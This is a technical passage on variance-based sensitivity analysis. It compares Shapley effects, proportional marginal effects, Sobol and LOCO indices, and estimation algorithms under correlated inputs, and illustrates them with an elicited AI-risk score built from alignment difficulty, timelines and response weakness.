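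Here F is the failure, $f_u$ is the density of the inputs in u, and $f_{u \mid F}$ is their density among failures. The ratio measures how much more common a value is among failures than in general. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying it by $p_t$ gives the probability of failure given $X_u$. If the inputs in u are uninformative, the ratio is always 1 and the index is zero. If they determine whether failure occurs, the ratio is $1/p_t$ at every failure point and the index is 100%. In the three-factor example with the 1% threshold, the probability of a crossing given T alone averages 12.9% over the cases that cross. By the identity, the index for T is therefore 12.1%.

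The analyst fits a density to half of the failure points, averages the ratio over the other half, and repeats this for each set of inputs that occurs in a random sample of orderings of the inputs. An equal split worked best in the tests. The method requires no further runs of the model.

The largest test was a linear model with 30 correlated Gaussian inputs and a failure probability of about 0.1%. Estimates of the closed indices stabilized once the sample contained 5,000 to 6,000 failure points. With 5,000 points, 100 random orders and a mixture of five Gaussian distributions as the density, the method recovered the target effects fairly well in 86 minutes on a desktop computer. Normalizing flows, a type of neural network that learns densities, took more than 26 hours and underestimated the large effects.

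The results were worse for a model of forest fires with ten inputs, in which wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel had a correlation of −0.8. Three density estimators gave similar target effects, but all missed the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suspect that the estimators had similar errors on a complicated density, or that the 200 orders used for all three were a poor sample. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right. This test used 5,400 failure points at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Plain simulation would need about 54 million runs to produce that many points, so for a slow model the analyst would have to obtain them by a more efficient method.

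Monteiro and colleagues also applied their method at each stage of an adaptive simulation, which approaches a rare failure through a series of rising thresholds. In a nonlinear function of 20 independent inputs, an input with a large linear term dominated the first stages and then became less important, while two inputs that the function multiplies together became steadily more important. The results at each stage apply only to the step from one threshold to the next, so they are not the target effects of the final failure.

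The same sample of failure points provides error bounds. If r is the range of an input's estimated additions over M random orders, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated effect lies within

$$\varepsilon = r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}$$

of its expected value. For a range of 0.5 and 100 orders, the 95% bound is 6.8 percentage points either way, too wide to separate T from R in the last row of the table. A bound of one point would take about 4,600 orders, or nearly three days at the speed of the 30-input test. A single bad density estimate can also inflate the range, and with it the bound.

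Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation of the bound, which is that the estimate is unbiased only if the fitted densities are right. More orders shrink the bound but do not reduce this bias, so an analyst could report a narrow interval around the wrong number. As a partial safeguard, she can first run the method on a linear Gaussian model with the same number of inputs and a similar failure probability, whose true effects she can calculate.

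## Choosing between Shapley effects and other indices

After specifying the dependence and choosing the output, the analyst has to choose an index that suits the decision her ranking will inform. Iooss and Prieur list four purposes. In prioritization, she looks for the input whose study would most reduce the output's uncertainty. In fixing, she looks for inputs that she can set to a single value without losing much. In variance cutting, she looks for inputs whose values she can learn to bring the output's remaining variance down to a target. In mapping, she looks for the inputs that push the output into a region of interest, and she can use target Shapley effects to find them. Iooss and Prieur conclude that Shapley effects do not serve variance cutting and serve prioritization only imprecisely, but identify inputs to fix, even under dependence. Their conclusions about variance cutting and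 prioritization hold, but the one about fixing needs heavy qualification.

### Research priorities and variance targets

An input's Shapley effect does not measure how much variance learning that input would remove. In the three-factor example, Y = R + 2D + T with a correlation of 0.5 between D and T, the Shapley effect of D is 57.8%. Learning D alone would remove 78.1% of the variance on average, which is D's first-order index. Learning D after T would remove 37.5% on average, and there is no order of learning the inputs in which D removes 57.8%.

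The first-order index is therefore the right one for choosing between single studies. Iooss and Prieur doubt that Sobol indices serve this purpose directly when inputs are dependent, because nobody can change the variance of one correlated input without affecting the others. That is a good reason not to add the indices up, but they can still be compared. Learning D also teaches the analyst something about T, and the first-order index includes both gains. Iooss and Prieur interpret the index this way in one of their own examples.

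Studies seldom determine an input exactly. In a linear model with Gaussian inputs, a study whose result has a squared correlation of λ with D removes λ times 78.1% of the output variance. A study that determined T exactly would remove 50%, which is more than any study of D with λ below 0.64 would remove.

If the budget covers two studies, rankings of single inputs can mislead. T comes second on both the first-order index and the Shapley effect, so the analyst might fund D and T, which together explain 87.5% of the variance, but D and R explain 90.6%. She should compare the closed Sobol indices of the sets she can afford. She should also use these indices to meet a variance target. To bring the remaining variance below 10%, she needs D and R, which leave 9.4%, rather than D and T, which leave 12.5%. The Shapley effects of D and R add up to only 70.3%, which would wrongly suggest that this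 pair falls far short of the target.

With many inputs there are too many sets to compare, but she can build one step by step, each time adding the input that explains the most given those already chosen. Here she would choose D and then R. This shortcut can miss inputs that are informative only together, such as the factors of a product.

Shapley effects do suit one kind of funding decision, where every study will go ahead and nobody can predict what order they will finish in. The Shapley effect is then the contribution a funder should expect from each study.

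### Which inputs the analyst can fix

Under dependence, fixing an input can mean three things, and they give different answers. Suppose the analyst wants to fix T.

She could set T to its mean and draw D from its conditional distribution given that value, which is what Iooss and Prieur mean by fixing. The variance of Y then falls by 50%, which is T's first-order index. She could instead write T's mean into the equation and leave the distribution of D unchanged. The model becomes R + 2D, and the variance falls from 8 to 5, a drop of 37.5%. Or she could replace T with its best prediction from D, which is 0.5D. The model becomes R + 2.5D, and the variance falls to 7.25, a drop of only 9.4%, which is T's total index. If D and T were independent, all three drops would be the same.

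The total index is the right index for simplifying a model, but a small value means only that the other inputs can substitute for the input in question. An analyst who replaced T with a constant because its total index was 9.4% would understate the variance by four times as much as she expected.

Iooss and Prieur argue that an input with a Shapley effect close to zero contributes neither through interactions nor through dependence, so she can fix it. This is true of an effect of exactly zero, because an input's additions are never negative and so cannot cancel. For a small effect, the guarantee depends on the number of inputs d. The total index has a weight of 1/d in the Shapley average, and every other term is zero or more, so

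$$S_{T_i} \le d \, \mathrm{Sh}_i$$

When the output is the product of 50 independent standard normal inputs, each input has a Shapley effect of 2% and a total index of 100%. Fixing any one input at its mean of zero would remove all the output variance.

Iooss and Prieur report a milder test. They simulated the ultrasonic inspection of a weld with 11 uncertain inputs, seven of them correlated, and found that three elastic coefficients each had a Shapley effect below 3%. Fixing all three at their means lowered the variance by 5.3%, close to the sum of their Shapley effects, roughly 6%. But these three inputs were independent of each other and of the other inputs, so the test doesn't show what happens when correlated inputs are fixed. Total indices would have worked as well for inputs like these.

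A large Shapley effect can also mislead, because the analyst may be able to delete an input that has one from the model without any loss. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022), which Iooss later co-wrote, withdraws the claim about fixing for this reason and states that Shapley effects cannot fully serve that purpose.

### Credit for an input the model does not use

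An unused input can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that the model uses, a result known as "Shapley's joke". The simplest case is the model Y = X₁ with an unused second input X₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The Shapley effect of X₂ is r²/2, the average of the share r² that it explains alone and the zero that it adds once X₁ is known. At r = 0.9, X₂ gets 40.5% of the variance.

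One can defend the result because X₂ carries information about Y, which would be useful to someone who could not observe X₁. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a setting in which it is useful to give credit for indirect influence. An auditor may suspect that a model discriminates through a proxy, as lenders did when they refused loans by neighbourhood. A measure that credits indirect influence can expose the link to an attribute that the model never receives.

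Many users, however, want to know which inputs the model uses. If the model is a black box, they cannot tell whether the 40.5% comes from a coefficient or from a correlation. Kumar and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly, who consider it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the function. In regression, the corresponding requirement is the exclusion property, under which a predictor with a coefficient of zero must have an importance of zero.

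An input that the model doesn't use can change even the Shapley effects of inputs with which it is uncorrelated. Herin and colleagues added an unused input to the Ishigami function, a standard test function with three inputs, and correlated it only with the first input. The Shapley effect of the third input also changed, because the third input interacts with the first.

An analyst who wrote the equation herself already knows which inputs it uses, so a positive Shapley effect for an unused input is less likely to mislead her. The bigger problem for her is that any correlated quantity she adds to the list reduces the shares of variance assigned to the others, as the pace of AI progress, Z, did in the three-factor example.

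### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues also average over orders, but they don't weight the orders equally. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) come from the proportional value, a rule from cooperative game theory. With two players, the Shapley value gives each player what they could earn alone plus half of the surplus from working together. The proportional value instead divides the surplus, and therefore the total, in proportion to what each could earn alone.

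The Shapley value is the same whether the worth of a set is its closed index or its total index, but the proportional value is not. In the model Y = X₁, the closed indices of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and r², so dividing the variance in proportion to them gives X₂ a share of r²/(1 + r²), even though X₂ is not in the model. The total indices are 1 − r² and 0, so using them gives X₂ no share. Herin and colleagues therefore use total indices.

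In the three-factor example, R keeps its 1 unit of variance, which leaves 7 units to divide between D and T in proportion to their total contributions. These are 3 and 0.75, a ratio of four to one, so D gets 5.6 units and T gets 1.4. The PME are 70% for D, 17.5% for T and 12.5% for R.

With more inputs, the rule assigns a weight to every order. Let w(u) be the total index of the set u, and let $C_j(\pi)$ be the first j inputs in the order π. The weight is

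$$p(\pi) \propto \frac{1}{w(C_1(\pi)) \, w(C_2(\pi)) \cdots w(C_d(\pi))}$$

and the PME of an input is the weighted average of what it adds to w. Because w measures what remains unexplained, the input that comes first in π is the one the analyst learns last. For D and T, the formula puts a weight of 80% on learning D before T and 20% on the reverse. D then contributes 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 units, as before. These weights have nothing to do with the order in which research will settle the two questions.

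If some total indices are zero, the formula divides by zero. Herin and colleagues extend it to this case by taking a limit, and then prove an exclusion theorem. Suppose no input is an exact function of the others, and let E be the largest set of inputs we can remove without changing the model's output. Then an input's PME is zero if it is in E and positive otherwise. If we add Z to the three-factor example, its PME is zero and the other three stay at 70%, 17.5% and 12.5%.

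Cho and Joseph show that an input the model hardly uses gets a very small proportional marginal effect (PME). In the model $X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $X_2$ is independent of both, the Shapley effect of $X_3$ is 20.3%, but its PME is 0.00005%.

PME also handle duplicates better than Shapley effects do. If the analyst lists timelines twice, in years and in months, the extended formula leaves D's PME at 70%, and the two versions of T split the 17.5%. However, PME can jump when a correlation reaches ±1. In the model Y = X₁, the PME of X₂ is zero at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 but 50% at exactly ±1, because one can then no longer tell from the joint distribution which of the two inputs the model uses.

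PME, which the literature presents as a remedy for correlation, also differ from Shapley effects when the inputs are independent. For $Y = X_1 + X_1X_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, the Shapley effects are 75% and 25%, because they split the interaction equally. The total indices are 100% and 50%, and the PME, which are proportional to them here, are 66.7% and 33.3%.

### Proportional marginal effects under strong correlation

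As the correlation between D and T approaches 1, their Shapley effects both approach 45%, but their PME approach 72% and 18%. The ratio between their PME is four to one at every correlation because their total contributions are 4(1 − ρ²) and 1 − ρ². Herin and colleagues consider it an advantage that PME rank inputs more clearly when the inputs are strongly correlated.

The PME has a further advantage when inputs are elicited. If the correlation of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in either direction, T's PME stays between 17.1% and 17.8%, a far narrower range than that of its Shapley effect. Whether T ranks above R still depends on the sign of the correlation, as it does for the Shapley effects.

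This stability is harder to achieve when the analyst has to estimate the total indices. At a correlation of 0.99, they are only 0.8% for D and 0.2% for T, and the PME divides 90% of the variance between the two inputs in proportion to these indices. If she estimated T's total index at 0.4% instead of 0.2%, T's PME would rise from 18% to 30%.

A test by Herin and colleagues shows the problem, though they do not remark on it. They modelled a robot arm with four segments. The model's output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm, and its inputs are the four segment lengths and four angles, with strong correlations among the lengths and among the angles. From 2,000 runs, they estimated a Shapley effect of 35.4% and a PME of 48% for the first length. The second length ranked second by Shapley effect, and the second angle ranked second by PME. No input had an estimated PME of zero,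 which Herin and colleagues found reassuring, since the equation contains all eight. But changing the first angle only turns the whole arm about the shoulder and leaves the distance unchanged, so by their own theorem its PME is exactly zero. The estimate was 4.9%, higher than those for the third and fourth lengths, which do affect the distance.

Cho and Joseph point out that, with noisy data, the estimated total index of an input with no effect may not be zero. They therefore select the active inputs first, compute PME only for those, and set the PME of the others to zero.

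The more serious risk for an analyst of elicited inputs is to take a correct PME of zero as a reason not to research an input, when it is only a reason to leave the input out of the equation. Z, the pace of progress, has a PME of zero because D and T already contain all the information it gives about Y. But if Z causes both D and T, learning its value would remove 56.25% of the variance of Y.

### Full and independent indices

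Mara and Tarantola took another approach, which they later developed with Annoni. They describe each input by four indices, two that include its dependence on other inputs and two that exclude it, and do not try to divide the variance among the inputs.

To compute the full indices of an input, the analyst puts that input first and removes from the others whatever it predicts about them. She then computes ordinary first-order and total indices for the new, independent inputs. For the independent indices, she puts the input last and removes from it whatever the others predict. The full first-order and independent total indices are the usual first-order and total indices, respectively. The full total and independent first-order indices are new.

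The three-factor example has no interactions, so the four indices reduce to two per input, a full value and an independent value. These are 78.1% and 37.5% for D, 50% and 9.4% for T, and 12.5% and 12.5% for R. The difference between the two values shows how much of an input's importance is shared with other inputs.

The first-order, total, full total and independent first-order indices are all useful if inputs both interact and depend on each other. Take the model $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, with a squared correlation of 0.5 between $X_1$ and $X_3$. The full total index of $X_3$ is 75%, but its independent first-order index is 0%, because once the analyst removes the part of $X_3$ that $X_1$ predicts, the rest affects $Y$ only through its interaction with $X_2$. The usual first-order and total indices of $X_3$ are both 25%, so an analyst who computed only those two might conclude that $X_3$ has no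 interactions and no dependence on other inputs.

Iooss and Prieur note that the analyst can fix an input if both of its total indices are zero. This is a sounder test than a small Shapley effect. However, the indices do not add up to 100%, and computing the two new ones requires transforming the inputs separately for each input. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the approach difficult to implement in practice.

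### Objections from statistics

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with LOCO (leave out covariates), the loss of predictive accuracy when a regression omits one predictor. Except for scaling, LOCO is the total Sobol index. A measure can change with the correlation among inputs even though the function stays the same. They call this correlation distortion and argue that it affects Shapley values as badly as it affects LOCO.

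Verdinelli and Wasserman object that Shapley values dilute credit among perfectly correlated inputs and also give credit to an unused input. If Y depends on all but one of d perfectly correlated predictors, with coefficient γ on each predictor it uses, an equal split gives the unused one γ²(d − 1)²/d. (Their paper prints γ²d², which is more than the whole variance.) Iooss and Prieur had presented Shapley effects as a way to overcome the problem of correlation, because these effects allocate shared contributions to individual inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values distribute the shared part, but doubt that this solves anything.

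They prefer a measure that depends on the function and not on the correlation. Their decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would take if the input were independent of all the others, divided by the input's variance. In a linear model, this is the squared coefficient, which is 4 for D and 1 for both T and R.

A measure that ignores correlation between inputs describes the equation, but an analyst who wants to know how uncertain she is about Y needs a measure that accounts for it, because the correlation is one of the beliefs she wants to analyse and not a distortion of them. For example, if short timelines and hard alignment tend to occur together, the risk score is more uncertain, and a measure that ignores the correlation cannot show where the extra variance comes from.

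Decorrelation also requires values of the function at combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, a trade-off that Verdinelli and Wasserman call a Faustian bargain. In one of their simulations, a predictor was closely tied to the square of the input of interest, and the estimates of decorrelated LOCO were far too low because the regression had been fitted without data at the required combinations. An analyst with a computer model avoids this bias because she can run the model at any combination, but some combinations may be impossible, which makes the output there meaningless.

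Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why an input's importance should depend on its contribution to every submodel, when most submodels predict badly. This is a strong objection in regression, since nobody would use those submodels. In sensitivity analysis, a submodel represents a state of knowledge in which the analyst has learned some inputs and not others, and she may well pass through several such states. Their complaint that a Shapley value has no direct interpretation is harder to answer. LOCO measures the loss from omitting one input, while a Shapley effect averages over situations, only some of which will arise. They recommend a normalized LOCO for general use, but allow that Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs, as is the case with elicited models.

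### Conditional and interventional value functions

Most of the debate in machine learning is about which value function to use when explaining single predictions. When only some inputs are known, a conditional value function averages the output over the other inputs, given the known values. An interventional value function also averages over the other inputs, but draws them from their usual joint distribution, as if someone had set the known inputs by hand.

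Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional value function. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with two binary inputs that are always equal, each value having probability one half. The second input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 or −1/4, depending on its value, with the conditional value function, and zero with the interventional one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland argued against the interventional version for applications in risk management because it evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated inputs.

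Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional value functions a "catch-22". Results from a conditional value function depend on which redundant inputs the analyst includes, while results from an interventional one depend on how the model behaves at unrealistic inputs. Other researchers have exploited this second dependence to build discriminatory models that appear fair. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

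The interventional version removes the credit for unused inputs, but it can also make shares of variance negative. In a linear model, the variance of the interventional average is the variance of the terms that belong to the set, which is the value function that gave T a negative share at a correlation of −0.8. PME give unused inputs no credit and never produce negative shares.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom. If a model multiplies independent inputs that are centred at zero, all of them get the same Shapley value, even if one is typically much larger than the rest. For variance this seems harmless. Doubling any factor of a product has the same effect on the output, so the output's scale cannot be attributed to one factor. A stronger objection is that people cannot tell from Shapley values how to act. In the paper's example, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, an individual with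 x = 1 gets a positive Shapley value of 2, yet raising x further would lower the output. Variance shares are even less informative because they have no sign, so an analyst cannot tell from D's 57.8% share of the variance whether harder alignment raises or lowers the risk.

### Causal claims need causal assumptions

The interventional value function is causal only in the narrow sense that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Their interventions change only the numbers, so they make no claim about causes in the world. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that Heskes and colleagues attempted the more ambitious task of estimating the causal contributions of the real features, for which they needed the causal relations among those features.

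The indices in the three-factor example depend only on the equation and the joint distribution of the inputs, and several causal explanations fit that distribution. The pace of progress could cause the correlation of 0.5 between D and T. Short timelines could make alignment harder by leaving less time for research. Or whatever makes systems hard to align could also change when they arrive. The table shows how much Y would rise if someone raised T or D by one standard deviation.

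| Source of the correlation | Effect of raising T | Effect of raising D |
|---|---|---|
| A shared driver causes both | 1 | 2 |
| T causes D | 2 | 2 |
| D causes T | 1 | 2.5 |

A policy that lengthened timelines would thus lower the risk score twice as much under the second story as under the other two, but each index has the same value under all three. Conditional averages can be confusing here, because *observing* a T one standard deviation higher raises the best guess of Y by 2 under every story. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the general point that conditional averaging can introduce causal effects that do not exist.

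Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the three-factor example with Z as a shared driver, this gives the same shares as rewriting the model in terms of independent parts. If there is no Z and T causes D, T gets 50% and D gets 37.5%. If D causes T instead, D gets 78.1% and T gets 9.4%. Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation, but it is unavoidable for a causal question, which cannot be answered from the data alone. Asymmetric Shapley values are still shares of variance, so an analyst who wants to know what a policy would do should compute its effect on Y directly.

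### A rule for choosing

The table gives all the indices for the three-factor example at a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the values for Z if it were included as a fourth input.

| Index | D | T | R | Sum | Z, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (also full first-order and full total) | 78.1% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 141% | 56.3% |
| Total (also independent first-order and independent total) | 37.5% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 59% | 0% |
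| Shapley effect | 57.8% | 29.7% | 12.5% | 100% | 21.4% |
| Proportional marginal effect | 70.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley effect with interventional value function | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Decorrelated LOCO, scaled to 100% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 100% | 0% |

D ranks first in every row. T ranks above R in four rows, below R on the total index, and equal to R on decorrelated LOCO. Listing Z would also lower D's Shapley effect to 44.8% and its total index to 25%, and T's to 21.4% and 6.3%. The other rows would not change.

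An analyst who has to pick one input to study should use the first-order index. If she can study several, or has a variance target, she should compare the closed indices of sets of inputs. To simplify the model, she should use the total index and replace the input with its prediction from the other inputs rather than with a constant.

If an analyst wants to describe what drives the uncertainty, she needs shares that are never negative and add up to 100%, which leaves Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects (PME). Shapley effects fit if she cares about the information each input carries about the output, and PME if she cares about which inputs the equation uses. Herin and colleagues advise reading the two together, and *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) does so for a model of the radiation doses organs receive in CT scans. An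 input with a large Shapley effect and a PME near zero matters mainly through its correlation with other inputs. If she intends to change an input, not just learn its value, she should set out the causal relations before computing any index.

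## Estimating the effects when the inputs can be sampled at will

The analyst has to estimate Shapley effects by simulation unless the closed formula for linear Gaussian models applies. The methods below assume that the model runs quickly and that she can draw inputs freely from their joint distribution. Most also need conditional sampling, where she draws some inputs given fixed values of the others. For example, a risk formula with elicited inputs and a normal copula meets all these conditions.

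Estimating Shapley effects can take many model runs for two reasons. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and about 3.6 million orderings, and the analyst has to decide how many of them to use. She also has to estimate a conditional variance for each subset she uses, which takes several model runs. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, treat the two problems separately, so she can combine any solution to one with any solution to the other.

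### The conditional variance of one set

Most estimators work with the variance that remains when the analyst knows every input outside a set u:

$$C(u) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-u})]$$

The average variance that remains when some inputs are fixed gives the same Shapley effects as explained variance and is easier to estimate. The sample variance of the runs at each fixed value is an unbiased estimate of the variance remaining there, even with very few runs. If explained variance is instead estimated by averaging a few runs at each fixed value and taking the variance of the averages, the result is too high because it includes part of the remaining variance, a third of it with three runs per value.

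To estimate C(u), the analyst draws values for the inputs outside u and holds them fixed. She draws the inputs in u several times from their conditional distribution, runs the model each time and computes the sample variance of the outputs. She repeats this with new fixed values and averages the variances. In the three-factor example, suppose u = {T} and the correlation between D and T is 0.5. If she draws D = 1, then T has a conditional mean of 0.5 and a conditional variance of 0.75, and the sample variance of the outputs is 0.75 on average. If the inputs have a normal copula, she converts the fixed inputs to normal scores, draws the other scores from their conditional normal distribution and converts those back to input values.

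Broto and colleagues compare this double Monte Carlo estimator with another, called pick-and-freeze. It uses two runs that share the values of the inputs in u but have separate conditional draws of the rest. The average product of the two outputs, minus the squared mean of Y, is the variance that u explains. Each estimate takes two runs instead of three, but products are noisy. For the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, the variance of pick-and-freeze at equal cost is 10/3 times that of double Monte Carlo. (Broto and colleagues print 40/9.)

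### Why swapping inputs between two samples fails

With independent inputs, conditional sampling is trivial. The analyst draws two independent input vectors and replaces the coordinates in a set u of the first vector with those of the second. The new vector has the same joint distribution as the original, and half the average squared difference between their outputs is C(u).

With correlated inputs, the new vector has the wrong distribution. If she replaces T in the three-factor example with the T from another draw, the new T is uncorrelated with the old D. Half the average squared difference is then 1 instead of 0.75, the variance remaining from T once D is known. For D, she gets 4 instead of 3. When she replaces D and T together, she gets the correct value of 7.

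Swapping correlated inputs gives effects of 62.5% for D, 25% for T and 12.5% for R. These look plausible and add up to 100%, so the error is easy to miss. They are the Shapley effects with the interventional value function, which is a different index and can give negative shares.

A similar mistake is possible even when every vector has the right joint distribution. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) take one group of inputs from a second sample and draw the rest conditionally on it. The new vector shares that group with the second sample, but under dependence it no longer shares the remaining inputs with the first. Jansen's estimator, which uses the squared difference from the first sample, therefore no longer estimates a conditional variance. When Plischke and colleagues correlated two inputs of the Ishigami function, Jansen's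 estimator differed from the valid results at every non-zero correlation, but an estimator based on products with the second sample still worked.

### Song, Nelson and Staum's algorithms

Song and colleagues proposed two algorithms that use double Monte Carlo, one for all orderings of the inputs and one for a random sample of orderings. The code that Song, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *R/shapleyPermRand.R*, provide for the random version follows these steps:

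1. Run the model on $N_v$ draws of all the inputs and estimate Var(Y) from the outputs.
2. Put the d inputs in a random order, and let u contain only the first of them.
3. Draw values for the inputs outside u, $N_o$ times. For each draw, sample the inputs in u $N_i$ times from their conditional distribution, run the model and compute the sample variance. The average of the $N_o$ sample variances is the estimate of C(u).
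4. Add the next input to u and repeat step 3, until only the last input is outside u. For the full set, use the estimate of Var(Y) from step 1.
5. Credit each input with the increase in C(u) when it joined u.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for m random orders, average each input's credits and divide by the estimate of Var(Y).

For the order T, D, R, the estimates of C(u) average 0.75, 7 and 8 as the inputs join, so T gets 0.75, D gets 6.25 and R gets 1. The analyst would learn the inputs in the reverse order, starting with R.

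Each order requires d − 1 conditional variances of $N_o N_i$ runs each. The exact version goes through all d! orders, so the total numbers of runs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:} &\quad N_v + d!\,(d-1)\,N_o N_i \\
\text{random:} &\quad N_v + m\,(d-1)\,N_o N_i
\end{aligned}$$

Iooss and Prieur ran both versions on the Ishigami function with a correlation between two of its three inputs. They had no exact values to compare with, so they used both versions to gain confidence in the estimates. With $N_v$ = 10,000 and $N_i$ = 3, each version took 730,000 runs. The exact version used $N_o$ = 20,000 (10,000 + 6 × 2 × 20,000 × 3), and the random version used m = 120,000 orders and $N_o$ = 1 (10,000 + 120,000 × 2 × 3).

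The two versions need the same number of runs here because three inputs have only six orders, and a sample of 120,000 random orders includes each one about 20,000 times. With ten inputs, $N_o$ = 1 and $N_i$ = 3, the exact version needs 3,628,800 × 9 × 3 runs, or about 98 million, not counting $N_v$. The random version with 10,000 orders needs 270,000. Going through all the orders takes time even without simulation. Broto and colleagues report that the exact version took more than ten minutes for ten inputs of a linear Gaussian model, where a formula gives the conditional variances.

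Song and colleagues recommend $N_i$ = 3 for both versions and $N_o$ = 1 for the random one. Broto and colleagues prove that $N_o$ = 1 is best for any unbiased estimator of the conditional variances. A new order takes as much computation as a second draw for the same order, but it reduces both the simulation noise and the error from trying only some of the orders, while the second draw reduces only the noise.

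### From orderings to sets

The exact version estimates the same quantities repeatedly. With ten inputs and $N_o$ = 1, it estimates the conditional variance of each input 362,880 times and that of each set of five inputs 14,400 times. The repetition reduces noise, but the analyst cannot lower the number of repetitions.

Plischke and colleagues therefore go through the sets of inputs instead of the orders. They estimate the worth of each of the $2^d - 1$ non-empty sets once, from a block of runs. They then compute what each set adds beyond its smaller subsets, called the Möbius inverse, and divide it equally among the set's members. For ten inputs, the algorithm needs 1,023 blocks, compared with over 36 million additions in a calculation that follows every order. It also gives the Shapley-Owen index of any pair or larger group, which order-based algorithms do not.

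On the Ishigami function with independent inputs and an unused fourth input, this algorithm had a summed squared error of 0.0001 after 15,360 runs, and Song and colleagues' exact version had one of 0.0035 after 14,848. This difference overstates the gain from using sets, because Plischke and colleagues also drew the inputs from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the input space more evenly than random draws, and swapped coordinates, which makes the estimate for the unused input exactly zero. An improved version of the ordering algorithm with the same two features did just as well. For 100 repetitions, the faster program took 5 seconds and the slower one about 2 minutes. This difference came mainly from the software, since a stripped-down version of the slower program took 6 seconds in the language of the faster one.

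The advantage of using sets instead of orderings grows with the number of inputs. For a test function with 15 inputs, the set algorithm finished in about 30 seconds, while the improved ordering algorithm had processed less than 1% of the additions in that time. Plischke and colleagues consider 20 inputs the practical limit if a model run takes almost no time. With blocks of 1,024 runs, 20 inputs require about a billion runs.

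They also ran it on a model of forest fires with ten inputs, using blocks of 16,384 runs, nearly 17 million in total. The output spans several orders of magnitude, and even with independent inputs, two estimators of the first-order and total indices disagreed at this sample size. The Shapley effects were more stable. Once wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel were correlated, only one of the two estimators was valid, so the analyst could no longer check the results by comparing them.

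### Dividing a limited number of runs among the sets

Giving every set of inputs the same number of runs is wasteful because medium-sized sets are numerous but each has a small weight in the Shapley average. Broto and colleagues derive the allocation of runs that minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimated effects. This allocation depends on how noisy the estimate for each set is, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. They therefore assume the estimates are equally noisy for all sets and, after a further approximation, give each set size the same number of runs. With ten inputs and 54,000 runs, each set of one input gets 200 estimates of its conditional variance, and each set of five gets 8.

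The random-order algorithm also divides the computation equally among set sizes. Broto and colleagues' procedure improves on it by using each estimate of C(u) in the effects of all the inputs, rather than only the two that join immediately before and after it. They compared the methods on a linear model with ten correlated Gaussian inputs, using 54,000 runs and 1,000 repetitions. The set procedure was more accurate than random orders, and double Monte Carlo was more accurate than pick-and-freeze.

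The gain can be calculated exactly for the three-factor example. The table gives the standard error of each estimated effect (the typical size of its random error) for 60,000 runs, which is enough for either 10,000 random orders or about 3,333 variance estimates for each of the six sets. The calculation treats Var(Y) as known.

| Input | Shapley effect | Standard error, random orders | Standard error, sets |
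|---|---|---|---|
| D, alignment difficulty | 57.8% | 0.53 points | 0.39 points |
| T, shortness of timelines | 29.7% | 0.54 points | 0.41 points |
| R, weakness of the response | 12.5% | 0.58 points | 0.55 points |

R gains the least because most of its error comes from C({D, T}), the noisiest of the six estimates. The analyst could discover this with a short pilot run and then assign more runs to {D, T}.

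### Goda's estimator and its weakness under dependence

Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, needs only (d + 1)N model runs for N random orders. For each order, the analyst draws two independent input vectors and runs the model on the first, x. She then replaces its coordinates one at a time with those of the second vector, in the given order, and runs the model after each replacement. If the output is f(z) before input j changes and f(z′) afterwards, the credit of input j is

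$$\frac{(f(x)-f(z'))^2}{2} - \frac{(f(x)-f(z))^2}{2} = \left(f(x) - \frac{f(z)+f(z')}{2}\right)\big(f(z)-f(z')\big)$$

For ten inputs, this takes 11 runs per order, compared with 27 for Song and colleagues' method. The last factor on the right also keeps the noise low for unimportant inputs, because if changing input j barely alters the output, input j gets close to zero credit in every order. An unused input gets exactly zero.

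This version relies on swapping, so it works only for independent inputs. For dependent inputs, Goda replaces each swap with a new conditional draw of all the inputs released so far. The estimator remains unbiased, but its variance may be large because z and z′ now differ in many coordinates instead of one. Even an input the model does not use gets a random credit in each order, and this noise averages out slowly.

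Using the same random numbers at every step of an ordering of the inputs can reduce the variance of the estimates. With a normal copula, the analyst assigns one standard normal draw to each input and builds all the conditional draws for that ordering from these draws. Hirono and Goda tested this on their flood model with exact conditional draws. Sharing random numbers reduced the variance by 73% when the parameters of the flood distribution had narrow ranges and by 67% when they had wide ranges.

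### Coupled Markov chains

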